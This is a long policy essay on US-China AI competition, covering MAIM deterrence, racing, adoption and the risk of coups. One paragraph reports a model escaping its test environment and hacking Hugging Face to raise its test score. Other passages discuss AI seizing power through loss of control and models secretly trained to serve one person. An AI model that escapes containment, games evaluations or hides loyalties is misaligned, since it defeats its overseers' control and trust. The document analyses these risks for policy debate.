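1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage, which secretly slows or spoils the work.
3. Overt sabotage, mainly cyberattacks that the rival is bound to notice.
4. Physical attacks on data centres or their power plants.
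5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They expect the physical attacks to be unnecessary. They want both sides to know the steps beforehand, so that neither mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war.

The threat works only if each side can see roughly what the other is doing. At first this would depend on spying. Later the two might allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that examine a data centre and report only whether it is breaking the rules, without revealing its secrets. Inspections would also show which data centres only run consumer services, so a nervous rival could leave them alone.

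The data centres also have to stay vulnerable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to limit their missile defences, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that neither side will fortify its AI projects. They also think fortification is impractical, since an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and bring total costs to several hundred billion dollars. They would put large data centres far from cities to keep people out of the way of an attack.

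Finally, both sides need some idea of what would trigger sabotage. The main red line in the paper is an "intelligence recursion", a form of recursive self-improvement in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. The paper's example is 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person.

Hendrycks and Khoja want the standoff to last for some years, until verified agreements can replace it. They argue that states rarely accept inspections without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage would provide one.

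### Seeing a dangerous advance in time

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. They list seven things that make nuclear deterrence reliable. A launch crosses an obvious line, and the victim can see it coming and knows who did it. The victim's own weapons would survive and get through. The weapons do not act by themselves, and both sides understand all of this. They conclude that AI deterrence lacks the clear line, the visibility, the known attacker and the shared understanding, and that the other three are uncertain.

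Hendrycks and Khoja reply that several of these conditions don't matter, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. A state disables the dangerous project before it is finished, so it doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike, and the sabotage can work even if nobody learns who did it. This removes some of the conditions, but the United States and China, unlike Iran, have nuclear weapons they could retaliate with. A state that strikes before a project is finished also depends even more on knowing how close it is to completion.

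Wildeford and Delaney's strongest point is that red lines are hard to draw, because a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a confrontation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AI systems building the next generation by themselves would be a clear enough line, and that deterrence can work without precise ones. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid.

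The power grid is an easier case than AI research because everyone notices a blackout, while outsiders can't easily tell when the research no longer needs human researchers. People may hand the work over to AI gradually, as they have already done with most of the coding.

David Abecassis, another critic, argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it takes months to years. They add that if it proved too fast, states could agree on earlier red lines and enforce them with inspections.

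MAIM therefore works best if AI improves at an intermediate speed. If progress is slow and even, China stays close behind and has little reason to attack. If progress is very fast, the leader may finish before China understands what is happening. At an intermediate speed, a project becomes threatening over some months, and a good intelligence service could follow it. Even then, aerial images of a data centre would not be enough to judge what its models can do. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues, as its central objection, that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges.

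### Believing the threat

Within months of the paper's publication, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned whether a state that did see the danger would act on it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* sums up their objections. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the rival's progress would hardly be good enough to justify starting a war. The two sides would watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and the likely result would be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

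The saboteur would also have to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

The RAND researchers also questioned whether even a believable threat would deter anyone. A state that ignores the threat loses, at worst, the project it would have given up by complying, so it may as well continue. Waltz argued that even a small chance of nuclear retaliation is enough to deter, but he was writing about a country that risked losing everything. A country that risks only some data centres has much less to fear, unless it expects the conflict to spread.

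In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja make a more modest claim for MAIM, that it would be useful even if it failed to stop a determined rival, because it would push that rival towards safer methods and force it to spend money on protection. They also say that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is partly right, but a declared policy of sabotage on suspicion gives each side another reason to fear the other's mistakes, and it would be hard to tell apart from preparation for an attack.

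Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper doesn't make clear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. MAIM has little support as a description of how governments already behave. Mazarr says that American officials assume they are ahead and will stay there, and that neither government seems to expect a sudden defeat. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) cites the paper as an example of hype about military AI. The paper is more convincing as a warning about how a government might behave if it expected to lose everything. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

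### A balance without sabotage

Some people at RAND also want a balance, but would reach it by making both countries harder to hurt. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses Cold War deterrence, because peace lasted when neither side could succeed with a first strike, while MAIM depends on both sides being ready to make one. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also gather better intelligence, keep up in AI and, above all, prepare its infrastructure and population for AI-driven attacks and accidents. It would disperse, conceal and harden its data centres, which is nearly the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

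Mazarr does not need the threat because he expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through "a thousand incremental steps", with no moment at which one side could impose its will. If he is wrong, promises and hardened data centres might not reassure a country that sees itself falling far behind. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) try to depend less on any forecast. They recommend preparations that would help the United States avoid disaster however AI develops, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down.

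### Chinese arguments for a balance

Chinese officials talk about equality more than deterrence. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government said that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their size or political system. It also opposed exclusive groups that hold other countries back, which describes Amodei's coalition well. Its diplomats usually call for an "equal and orderly multipolar world" rather than a world run by two powers.

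This is a serious argument about legitimacy, because people in China did not choose the American government and cannot vote it out. A Chinese citizen who dislikes the Communist Party may still not want Washington to decide which technologies China can have. But the principle is also convenient for the Party, because an equal right for every political system includes an autocracy's right to use AI on its own people.

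The Chinese experts whom Mazarr describes sound calmer about strategy than Hendrycks and colleagues. He writes that, according to most reports on Chinese official thinking, these experts don't see China approaching a decisive disadvantage. They think that using AI widely matters as much as having the best model, and that freely available Chinese models will win China influence abroad over time. A government that thinks this way has little reason to sabotage American data centres, though it could change its mind if the gap with the United States widened quickly.

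### A rival as a check on the leader

A balance of power may also protect people from the leading power. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state with a monopoly on superintelligence could reshape the world on its own terms, and that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian government unshakable. Hendrycks and Khoja add that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. Amodei also fears misuse by democracies, so he can hardly dismiss the worry. If a second power exists, other countries can turn to it when the first mistreats them.

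Patel's objection that Amodei was arguing against any spread of AI also supports the case for a balance. Any two rivals might fight because each overrated its chances of winning, so Amodei's reasoning would mean that only one state or bloc should ever have powerful AI.

Amodei conceded a lot when he accepted that AI will spread. If China will eventually have powerful AI, there will be two AI powers whatever the United States does. A US lead only delays that and influences the rules set beforehand. The dangers of a balance between two powers then also count against Amodei's plan, unless the rules agreed in the meantime make that balance safer.

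### Peace abroad and repression at home

Amodei's better argument against a balance is that repression could continue even if the peace were stable, as it did during the Cold War. In 1956, while the United States was restraining Britain and France over Egypt, Soviet tanks crushed an uprising in Hungary. The United States, showing the caution that Waltz admired in both powers, did not intervene to help the Hungarians.

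Communist rule in Hungary ended in 1989, once the Soviet Union no longer enforced it. Amodei fears that AI-run repression would make that kind of ending impossible. Wildeford and Delaney raise a milder version of the same objection to MAIM, arguing that accepting MAIM would lock in the present balance of power and give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic.

This repression is the most serious drawback of a balance, but an American lead might not prevent it. Patel imagined a North Korea whose AI was much worse than everyone else's but still good enough to keep its government in power. Watching citizens and censoring what they read may not require the best model. To prevent it, democracies would have to deny autocracies almost all useful AI or overthrow them, and Amodei doubts that overthrowing them all is possible. A lead might let democracies bargain for limits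 on surveillance, but any autocracy that agreed would be weakening its own hold on power.

Amodei offered Patel a different approach. Perhaps everyone in an authoritarian country could have their own AI model that protected them from surveillance, and the government might not be able to ban such models without losing the benefits of AI. He admitted that similar hopes for the internet and social media had failed, but he still thought the approach "worth a try".

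## The case against racing for a lead

Some critics think the race is more dangerous than either of its possible winners. They reject Amodei's plan for a lead, and they see little safety in two AI powers racing each other. They doubt that anyone can yet control AI far more capable than people, and they think it would hardly matter which country built such a system if control failed.

### Tegmark's suicide race

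Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who founded the Future of Life Institute, replied to the entente strategy in October 2024, the same month that Amodei proposed it. In *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion*, he argues that the strategy is bad for American security, whatever anyone thinks of China. Step by step, his argument runs:

1. The coalition's plan to scale up quickly is a plan to race to AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people.
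2. If the West races, China will race too, and both will cut corners on safety.
3. At that pace, someone will build AGI before anyone knows how to control it or give it reliably good goals.
4. AGI that nobody controls will take power from people by default, including from the government that built it.
5. Both countries therefore lose if either one finishes.

Tegmark calls the AI race a suicide race because both sides lose heavily as soon as either one finishes it. In an ordinary arms race, the winner ends up better off than the loser.

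The case against racing depends mostly on the claim that AGI will arrive before anyone knows how to control it. Tegmark says companies mostly train models not to say harmful things, which may leave the models just as likely to do harm. He expects the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other software, and he thinks research on controlling such combinations has barely begun. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for control. If a company claims to have a secret plan, he will say it is lying, because a company with a real plan would have reason to share it. If it lost the race, it would be far better off if the winner could control its AGI.

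An incident in July 2026 gave him some support. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, OpenAI's most advanced model broke out of its closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a higher score on an internal test. OpenAI failed to contain the model, but cheating on a test is much less extreme than taking over a country.

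In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei disputes that AI would seize power by default, though he accepts that a country of geniuses would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. People who expect it to make that choice usually argue that AI trained on many kinds of task learns that power helps with all of them. Amodei replies that real models don't pursue a single goal so relentlessly, because they absorb a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text. Still, he expects some models to develop strange and persistent behaviour, some of it destructive, and considers this a real risk.

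The case for racing depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of its AI. If losing control is nearly certain, no government should want to win. If the chance is one in ten, the winner would probably stay in control, so a government has to weigh the risk of losing control against the danger of losing to a rival.

Tegmark also overstates his case when he says that a Western race "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one. The Chinese experts whom Mazarr describes care as much about using AI widely as about having the best model. But Amodei expects both countries to race by default. If he is right, American restraint would prevent a race only if China agreed to hold back too.

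### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against a race to superintelligence without taking a position on how likely people are to lose control of it. They accept, for the sake of argument, the assumptions that make a race attractive, and work out what else would follow from them. These assumptions are that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

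The advantage would be decisive only if superintelligence brought a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could keep up with a gradual one, and also defeated nuclear deterrence. But a government that expected its nuclear weapons to become useless would have a strong reason to attack first. China or Russia might strike American data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones, and gamble that the war would stay limited. MAIM relies on much the same threat to hold countries back. Katzke and Futerman treat it as a reason not to start racing, and cite Amodei's "eternal 1991" as the kind of language that would alarm the Chinese and Russian governments.

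They consider three ways the United States might race without a serious risk of war, and doubt all of them. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. It might hide the project, but its electricity use, construction and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or China might prefer racing to fighting because it expected to win, but that would happen only if the race were so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

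If China can steal the research, the United States gains little by racing, and if China can't, it has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which players who fell behind regularly went to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

If AI could give one country a decisive lead, losing control of it would also be more harmful and more likely. AI that could defeat every other country's army could defeat its owner's too. To get so far ahead of other countries' AI, it would probably have to improve extremely fast, for example by automating AI research. Safety methods that worked on one generation might then fail on the next before anyone could replace them. Competition would also push governments to move resources from safety to making AI more capable.

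Finally, the people who controlled superintelligence would have as large an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. They might be a company, the head of a project or part of the national security establishment. A race would require them to work quickly and in secret, with little chance for the public to object.

### Whether either side would rather hold back

Two countries might race even if both would be better off holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem this way. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma instead, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it believes the other will.

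In one example, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these scores, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 12 percent chance that its rival will do the same.

That result depends on how bad it is for a country to be the only one that holds back. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments regard being at a rival's mercy as the worst outcome, yet they score it only one point below a race. If it scored minus 50, a country would have to be about 86 percent confident that its rival would also hold back. Amodei's fear of a permanent dictatorship is a reason to think that losing would be far worse than racing. If a race would probably end in war or a loss of control, the difference between losing and racing is smaller, and trusting a rival is less risky.

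Katzke and Futerman also show how a rational government could end up racing. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling its superintelligence, which leaves a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, and it regards that as equally catastrophic. It will therefore go ahead, despite the risk to everyone else. To change its mind, an agreement would have to bring the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent. (The threshold would be higher if the United States also counted the risks of war and of a coup at home.)

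### Power inside the winning country

Even if the United States wins the race and its AI follows orders, someone has to give those orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy.

The reason is the one that Amodei gives for fearing dictators: AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. Davidson and colleagues have in mind AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and they describe three ways it could lead to a coup:

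- **Open loyalty:** a leader replaces staff with AI that obeys only that leader.
- **Secret loyalty:** someone trains a model to serve one person while it appears to serve everyone, and nobody else can easily tell.
- **Exclusive access:** senior people in a company or government keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it to gain power until they can stage a coup.

They think the likeliest culprits are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects.

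Similarly, Amodei says in *The Adolescence of Technology* that his main fear about autonomous weapons is too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Democracies have safeguards against using their armed forces on their own citizens, but he thinks AI could get around them because it needs so few operators, and he says some are already weakening. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive might have to oversee such weapons directly, and that AI companies could promise not to build or stockpile military hardware. In August 2026, he conceded that AI tends to concentrate power and called for rules to limit the power of the leading AI companies (Fortune, 2026).

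Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to check their models for secret loyalties and to share their best systems with several independent groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. A hurried race would make most of these safeguards harder to keep, because checks take time and sharing a system gives spies more places to steal it from. Amodei's plan carries less risk of a seizure of power than Aschenbrenner's, because one person would find it harder to capture several private companies than a single government project. But under either plan, no foreign state could easily stop someone who seized power in a country far ahead of all others.

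### If the lead is wide and control is partly solved

Tegmark assumes that both sides will be in a hurry. Amodei wants to get a lead mainly by denying China chips, so that American companies have time to be more careful. If that works, the United States may solve more of the control problem before it builds the most dangerous systems.

Whether the leader has enough time to make its AI safe depends on how hard that is. Tegmark thinks AGI would be worth waiting for even if it took another couple of decades, whereas Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months. A year or two might be enough to fix known faults in a model that mostly behaves well, but probably not if researchers still need a fundamentally new method.

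On Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, a wide lead increases the danger of war. A rival that is close behind may prefer to keep racing, but one that expects to lose has less reason to hold off attacking. They also doubt that a country could build a wide lead gradually, because rivals would see it happening and the technology would spread. If they are right, slow progress would never give any country a decisive advantage, and China would have no need to attack. War is therefore most likely when a country has a wide lead and its AI is improving very fast, which is also when a temporary lead is most likely to become a lasting one.

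Better control could make a coup easier, because AI that reliably follows orders will follow a usurper's orders too. Katzke and Futerman want superintelligence to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, as a good soldier refuses an illegal order. That is a different technical goal from obedience, and people would have to agree on the principles. So a wide lead and partial control address a good deal of Tegmark's argument, but much less of the argument in *The Manhattan Trap*.

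### A halt, a treaty or a joint project

Tegmark wants countries to go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and use for specific goals, such as discovering drugs or driving cars. He thinks they should not allow AGI until its makers can show that it is safe, just as they don't allow companies to sell untested medicines. He wants the makers to prove this with numbers, and notes that regulators require the risk of a nuclear meltdown to be below 0.0001 percent a year. The 10 percent chance of catastrophe in Katzke and Futerman's example is 100,000 times that limit.

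He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest, as they did for aircraft and medicines. They could then align their rules and together press other countries to follow. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. But nobody has a test that could show AI to be controllable to anything like the standard of a nuclear reactor, so Tegmark's rule would amount to an indefinite ban on AGI until someone devised one.

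Katzke and Futerman propose an agreement not to build superintelligence, with inspections to check that both sides comply. They expect inspections to work because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy. That assumption was doubtful in 2024 and is more doubtful now, because AI companies sell models to the public that can also do AI research, and the same data centres can serve customers during the day and train a new model at night.

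Others want countries to build advanced AI together. Katzke and Futerman mention a 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium, as well as calls for a global moratorium. A joint project would remove the fear that a rival will build it first. But it would also put the strongest AI in one place, which Davidson and colleagues want to avoid. Each member would therefore need some way to stop the others from misusing it.

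Many people who work on AI have asked for something more modest. In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help them plan for a slowdown and make one possible in case AI began to improve faster than people could understand or control (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

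### Amodei's reply

In January 2026, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't build it, others will build it nearly as fast. He also argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He saw no way to persuade them to stop, given how valuable AI is and the "lack of any meaningful enforcement mechanism".

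A year earlier, Amodei had said on ChinaTalk that only very strong evidence of danger could make two competing superpowers pause. The existing arguments worried him, but he said they were nowhere near strong enough. He also understood that American officials who had tried to discuss AI safety with China had met with little interest. He expected to learn a lot about the danger over the next year or year and a half.

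Nineteen months later, he called for a slowdown himself. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned. Coxon said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, according to Fortune (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported a voluntary slowdown. Amodei's new position is hard to reconcile with his January claim that slowing down was untenable, though he still wants any coordination with authoritarian governments limited to what the democracies can verify.

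His doubts about enforcement are also hard to reconcile with his case for export controls. He calls chips and the machines that make them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and he thinks export controls can keep China from acquiring a million chips, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. If so, inspectors should have a fair chance of finding a large secret project. However, a treaty would depend on China letting inspectors in, while export controls depend only on sellers refusing to sell.

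The inspectors' job would also get harder each year. At Amodei's rate of a fourfold efficiency gain each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 25,000 next year and 1,600 in three years. A treaty that limited only large data centres would soon fail to cover dangerous projects, unless it also slowed research into more efficient training methods.

Amodei and Tegmark disagree most about the burden of proof. Amodei told supporters of a pause that they must show AI is dangerous, while Tegmark wants companies to show that it is safe. Amodei is probably right that it would take evidence of danger to move Washington and Beijing. But if AI improves as fast as he expects, conclusive evidence may arrive too late for anyone to negotiate a treaty.

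### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be first with self-improving AI, although the company warns that people might lose control of such AI or that it might put too much power in a few hands. They call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that the statement gained more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The share sale nevertheless raised over $81 billion, the most of any company ever.

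Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, summarises three more specific charges that the Center for AI Safety makes against Anthropic. The Center says that Anthropic warns the public about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. It also says that the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause when it revised its responsible scaling policy in February 2026, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

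The signatories agree on little else. Tegmark signed, as did Dan Hendrycks, who favours deterrence between two powers, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Their signatures are good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but not that every signatory would support a halt.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement publicly. Amodei's argument that others would build powerful AI nearly as fast partly answers the charge of racing. In January, shortly before the company dropped its commitments, he also wrote that its experience with the responsible scaling policy showed how easily such rules become too rigid. He wrote that lines that seem important in advance can look silly later.

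That is a reasonable defence of revising a policy, but a weaker defence of dropping the promise to pause. Amodei had used the policy as an example of how one company's restraint spreads to its competitors, and a retreat could spread in the same way. Without that promise, Anthropic faces the same problem of trust with OpenAI as the United States does with China, except that Congress could pass a law binding both companies.

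## The case that putting AI to use matters more than leading

Amodei and Tegmark both expect the first country to build sufficiently capable AI to transform the world within a few years, either by winning or by losing control of the AI. Other writers doubt that being first would change so much. They think a country gains power from a technology by using it in factories, hospitals, offices and ministries, which takes far longer than inventing it. If so, a country whose models are a few months behind could still be stronger.

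### Ding's account of industrial revolutions

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the historical case in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies general-purpose technologies, which have so many uses that they eventually change most of the economy, as electricity did. To explain the rise of a great power, Ding looks at which country spread such a technology most widely, while other scholars often point to dominance of the newest industries.

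His theory and the usual one give different answers for 1870 to 1914. Germany excelled in the new industries. Its companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes, it was among the leaders in electrical equipment, and other countries envied its universities. Yet the United States became the most productive economy.

Ding credits machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, which cut metal so precisely that parts became interchangeable. British engineers had invented many of the early ones, but American manufacturers used them to make guns, then sewing machines, farm equipment, bicycles and cars. The methods could spread between industries because the United States trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, many of them at new technical colleges, and those engineers agreed on standard sizes for things like screws. Dyes were profitable but had few uses in other industries. Electricity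 had far more uses, but most factories gained little from it until they rebuilt their production lines around electric motors, largely after 1914.

In 2023 Ding told the Senate Intelligence Committee that, by one estimate, 93 percent of the productivity gains in high-income countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. He argued that a country's ability to adopt technology can therefore predict its long-term growth better than its ability to invent.

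Ding's theory conflicts with Amodei's claim that a lead in AI could become a lead in everything, but it doesn't imply that China will win. In a paper that ChinaTalk quoted, Ding argued that China had a "diffusion deficit", meaning it was better at inventing technology than at adopting it, so people who looked only at its inventions overestimated its power. He reached that view before China began its current campaign to spread AI.

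Ding's theory may not apply well to AI, for two reasons. First, in his cases, other countries could get hold of the invention. Britain banned exports of much of its machinery until 1843, but Americans learned the techniques anyway. A country that never got powerful AI would have nothing to adopt. Second, machine tools spread only as fast as people could learn to use them, whereas a country of geniuses would include its own engineers. The theory fits best if AI remains a tool that people have to master.

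### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI is a normal technology and will remain one for the foreseeable future. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, also recommends treating it as one. They use "normal" for technologies as important as electricity and the internet.

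Their prediction depends on separating three stages that people often run together. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product. Each stage has its own speed limit. Citing Ding, they argue that a technology has its main effects only once it spreads through the productive parts of the economy, which they expect to take decades. One of their examples is software for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed about two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

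Narayanan and Kapoor reject both Amodei's timetable and his picture of AI as a "country". They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, and they consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. They also reject the idea of a sudden takeoff, which could turn a short lead into a lasting one. A lead of a year or two would matter much less if AI's effects took 30 years to arrive.

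AI improved quickly after they wrote this, and their later position allows more for rapid progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organisation that will study what slows AI's effects on society. They expect abilities to keep improving fast and take recursive self-improvement seriously. But they still think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on the technology.

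They sort opinions about AI by whether people take seriously its potential to transform society and whether they take seriously the obstacles. They accuse many AI chief executives of ignoring the obstacles, and link to Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* as an example. That is a little unfair, because the essay discusses slow experiments at length and rejects the idea of a century's progress in a year. They say some of the industry's strongest critics make the same mistake by relying mainly on slowing AI down, a criticism that fits Tegmark better than the earlier one fits Amodei.

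Sceptics doubt that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, because clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptics are right about trials but stop too early, because governments could ask whether computer simulations might replace some tests and whether regulators could work differently. By the same reasoning, a country that reformed its institutions could benefit more from AI than a rival with a better model.

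The position Kapoor and colleagues take in 2026 is compatible with Amodei's geniuses existing soon. It conflicts with his view of how quickly the geniuses would change the balance of power. It also conflicts with the hope that only one side would have them, because Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available.

They also see a "growing chasm" between open-ended tasks and tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has advanced rapidly. They had leading AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers rejected. This is evidence about what the agents could do in 2026, and better models may soon make it out of date. It doesn't bear on whether organisations would be slow to use an agent that wrote excellent papers.

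### How widely the two countries use AI

China's government made AI adoption a national programme in August 2025, when the State Council, China's cabinet, launched "AI Plus". The targets are more than 70 percent use of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, said in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) that the programme will continue through the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. Its priorities include mining, work at heights and disaster response. China has also set up more than 30 pilot bases where companies can test AI in practice and turn the results into common standards, similar to what American engineers did when they standardised screws.

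The programme does not prove that China is ahead. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from a Washington think tank, compares three surveys that disagree even about which country is leading:

| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations using AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
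| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

Even the first survey found American organisations slightly ahead in building AI fully into their work. CSIS calculates from Microsoft's percentages that about 58 million Americans and 150 million Chinese use AI, so the United States leads per person and China leads in total.

China's official count is much higher. The China Internet Network Information Center counted more than 700 million users of generative AI in the first half of 2026, over half the population, as reported in Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026). Rapid growth in use explains only part of the difference from Microsoft's figure, because the center had already counted more than 500 million users in mid-2025. The choice of method can therefore affect the figures more than any real gap between the two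 countries.

Chinese workers and companies also report heavy use of AI. In a survey by Peking University, the recruitment platform Zhaopin and others, 47.8 percent of professionals said they used AI every day, up 16.3 percentage points in a year, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Respondents are probably more likely than Chinese workers overall to work at a computer. KPMG found that 81 percent of Chinese companies in its sample had deployed AI agents in their technology departments, compared with 69 percent worldwide.

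Figures for industry are harder to interpret. The planning agency put the "penetration rate" of AI in key industries above 80 percent, without defining the term. A day later, an industry ministry official said that just over 30 percent of major manufacturers were applying AI, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). Both could be right if the planning agency counted any use at all. The ministry's figure probably better reflects how many manufacturers use AI, though neither figure measures how much they gain from it.

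China has a clearer advantage in factory robots, with about 2 million in operation in 2024, five times as many as the United States. The United States is ahead in cloud computing, which lets a company start using a new model without buying its own computers. CSIS concludes that it is unclear whether China has an advantage in adoption. That makes it hard to argue that the United States has already lost, or is safely winning, the contest that Ding considers decisive.

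Some prominent Americans nevertheless want their country to copy China's priorities. Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal, and Selina Xu argue that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence distracts American companies from near-term uses of AI. CSIS points out that both approaches are gambles. The United States has invested heavily in expectation of gains from the best models. China subsidises whole industries, which encourages competition and lowers prices but can also destroy profits, as happened with electric cars.

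### Selling the American technology stack

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, sees the importance of adoption as a reason to sell chips to China. In May 2025 he told investors that China would have AI in any case, and that the open question was whether it would run on American technology. The "stack" consists of the chips, the software that runs on them, the data centres and the models.

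His argument depends on how hard it is to switch chips. Developers write AI programs with Nvidia's software, CUDA, which is made for Nvidia's chips. Moving a program to another company's chips takes work, so people who start with Nvidia tend to stay. If the United States refuses to sell, Chinese developers will write for Huawei's chips instead. Huawei will earn the money to improve them and can later offer the rest of the world a complete Chinese stack.

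Some American officials have agreed. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, also treated worldwide market share as a measure of who was winning. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan made exporting the American AI stack official policy, but the exports were meant for allies and partners, so a person can support that policy without supporting the sale of advanced chips to China.

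Nvidia would profit from Huang's advice. He has estimated the Chinese market for AI chips at about $50 billion, and Nvidia earned some $17 billion in China in the financial year ending January 2025. Anthropic has the opposite commercial interest.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei answered the argument by comparing chip sales to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. In his view, who makes the chips hardly matters if they let the Chinese government build a country of geniuses in the few years when that is most important.

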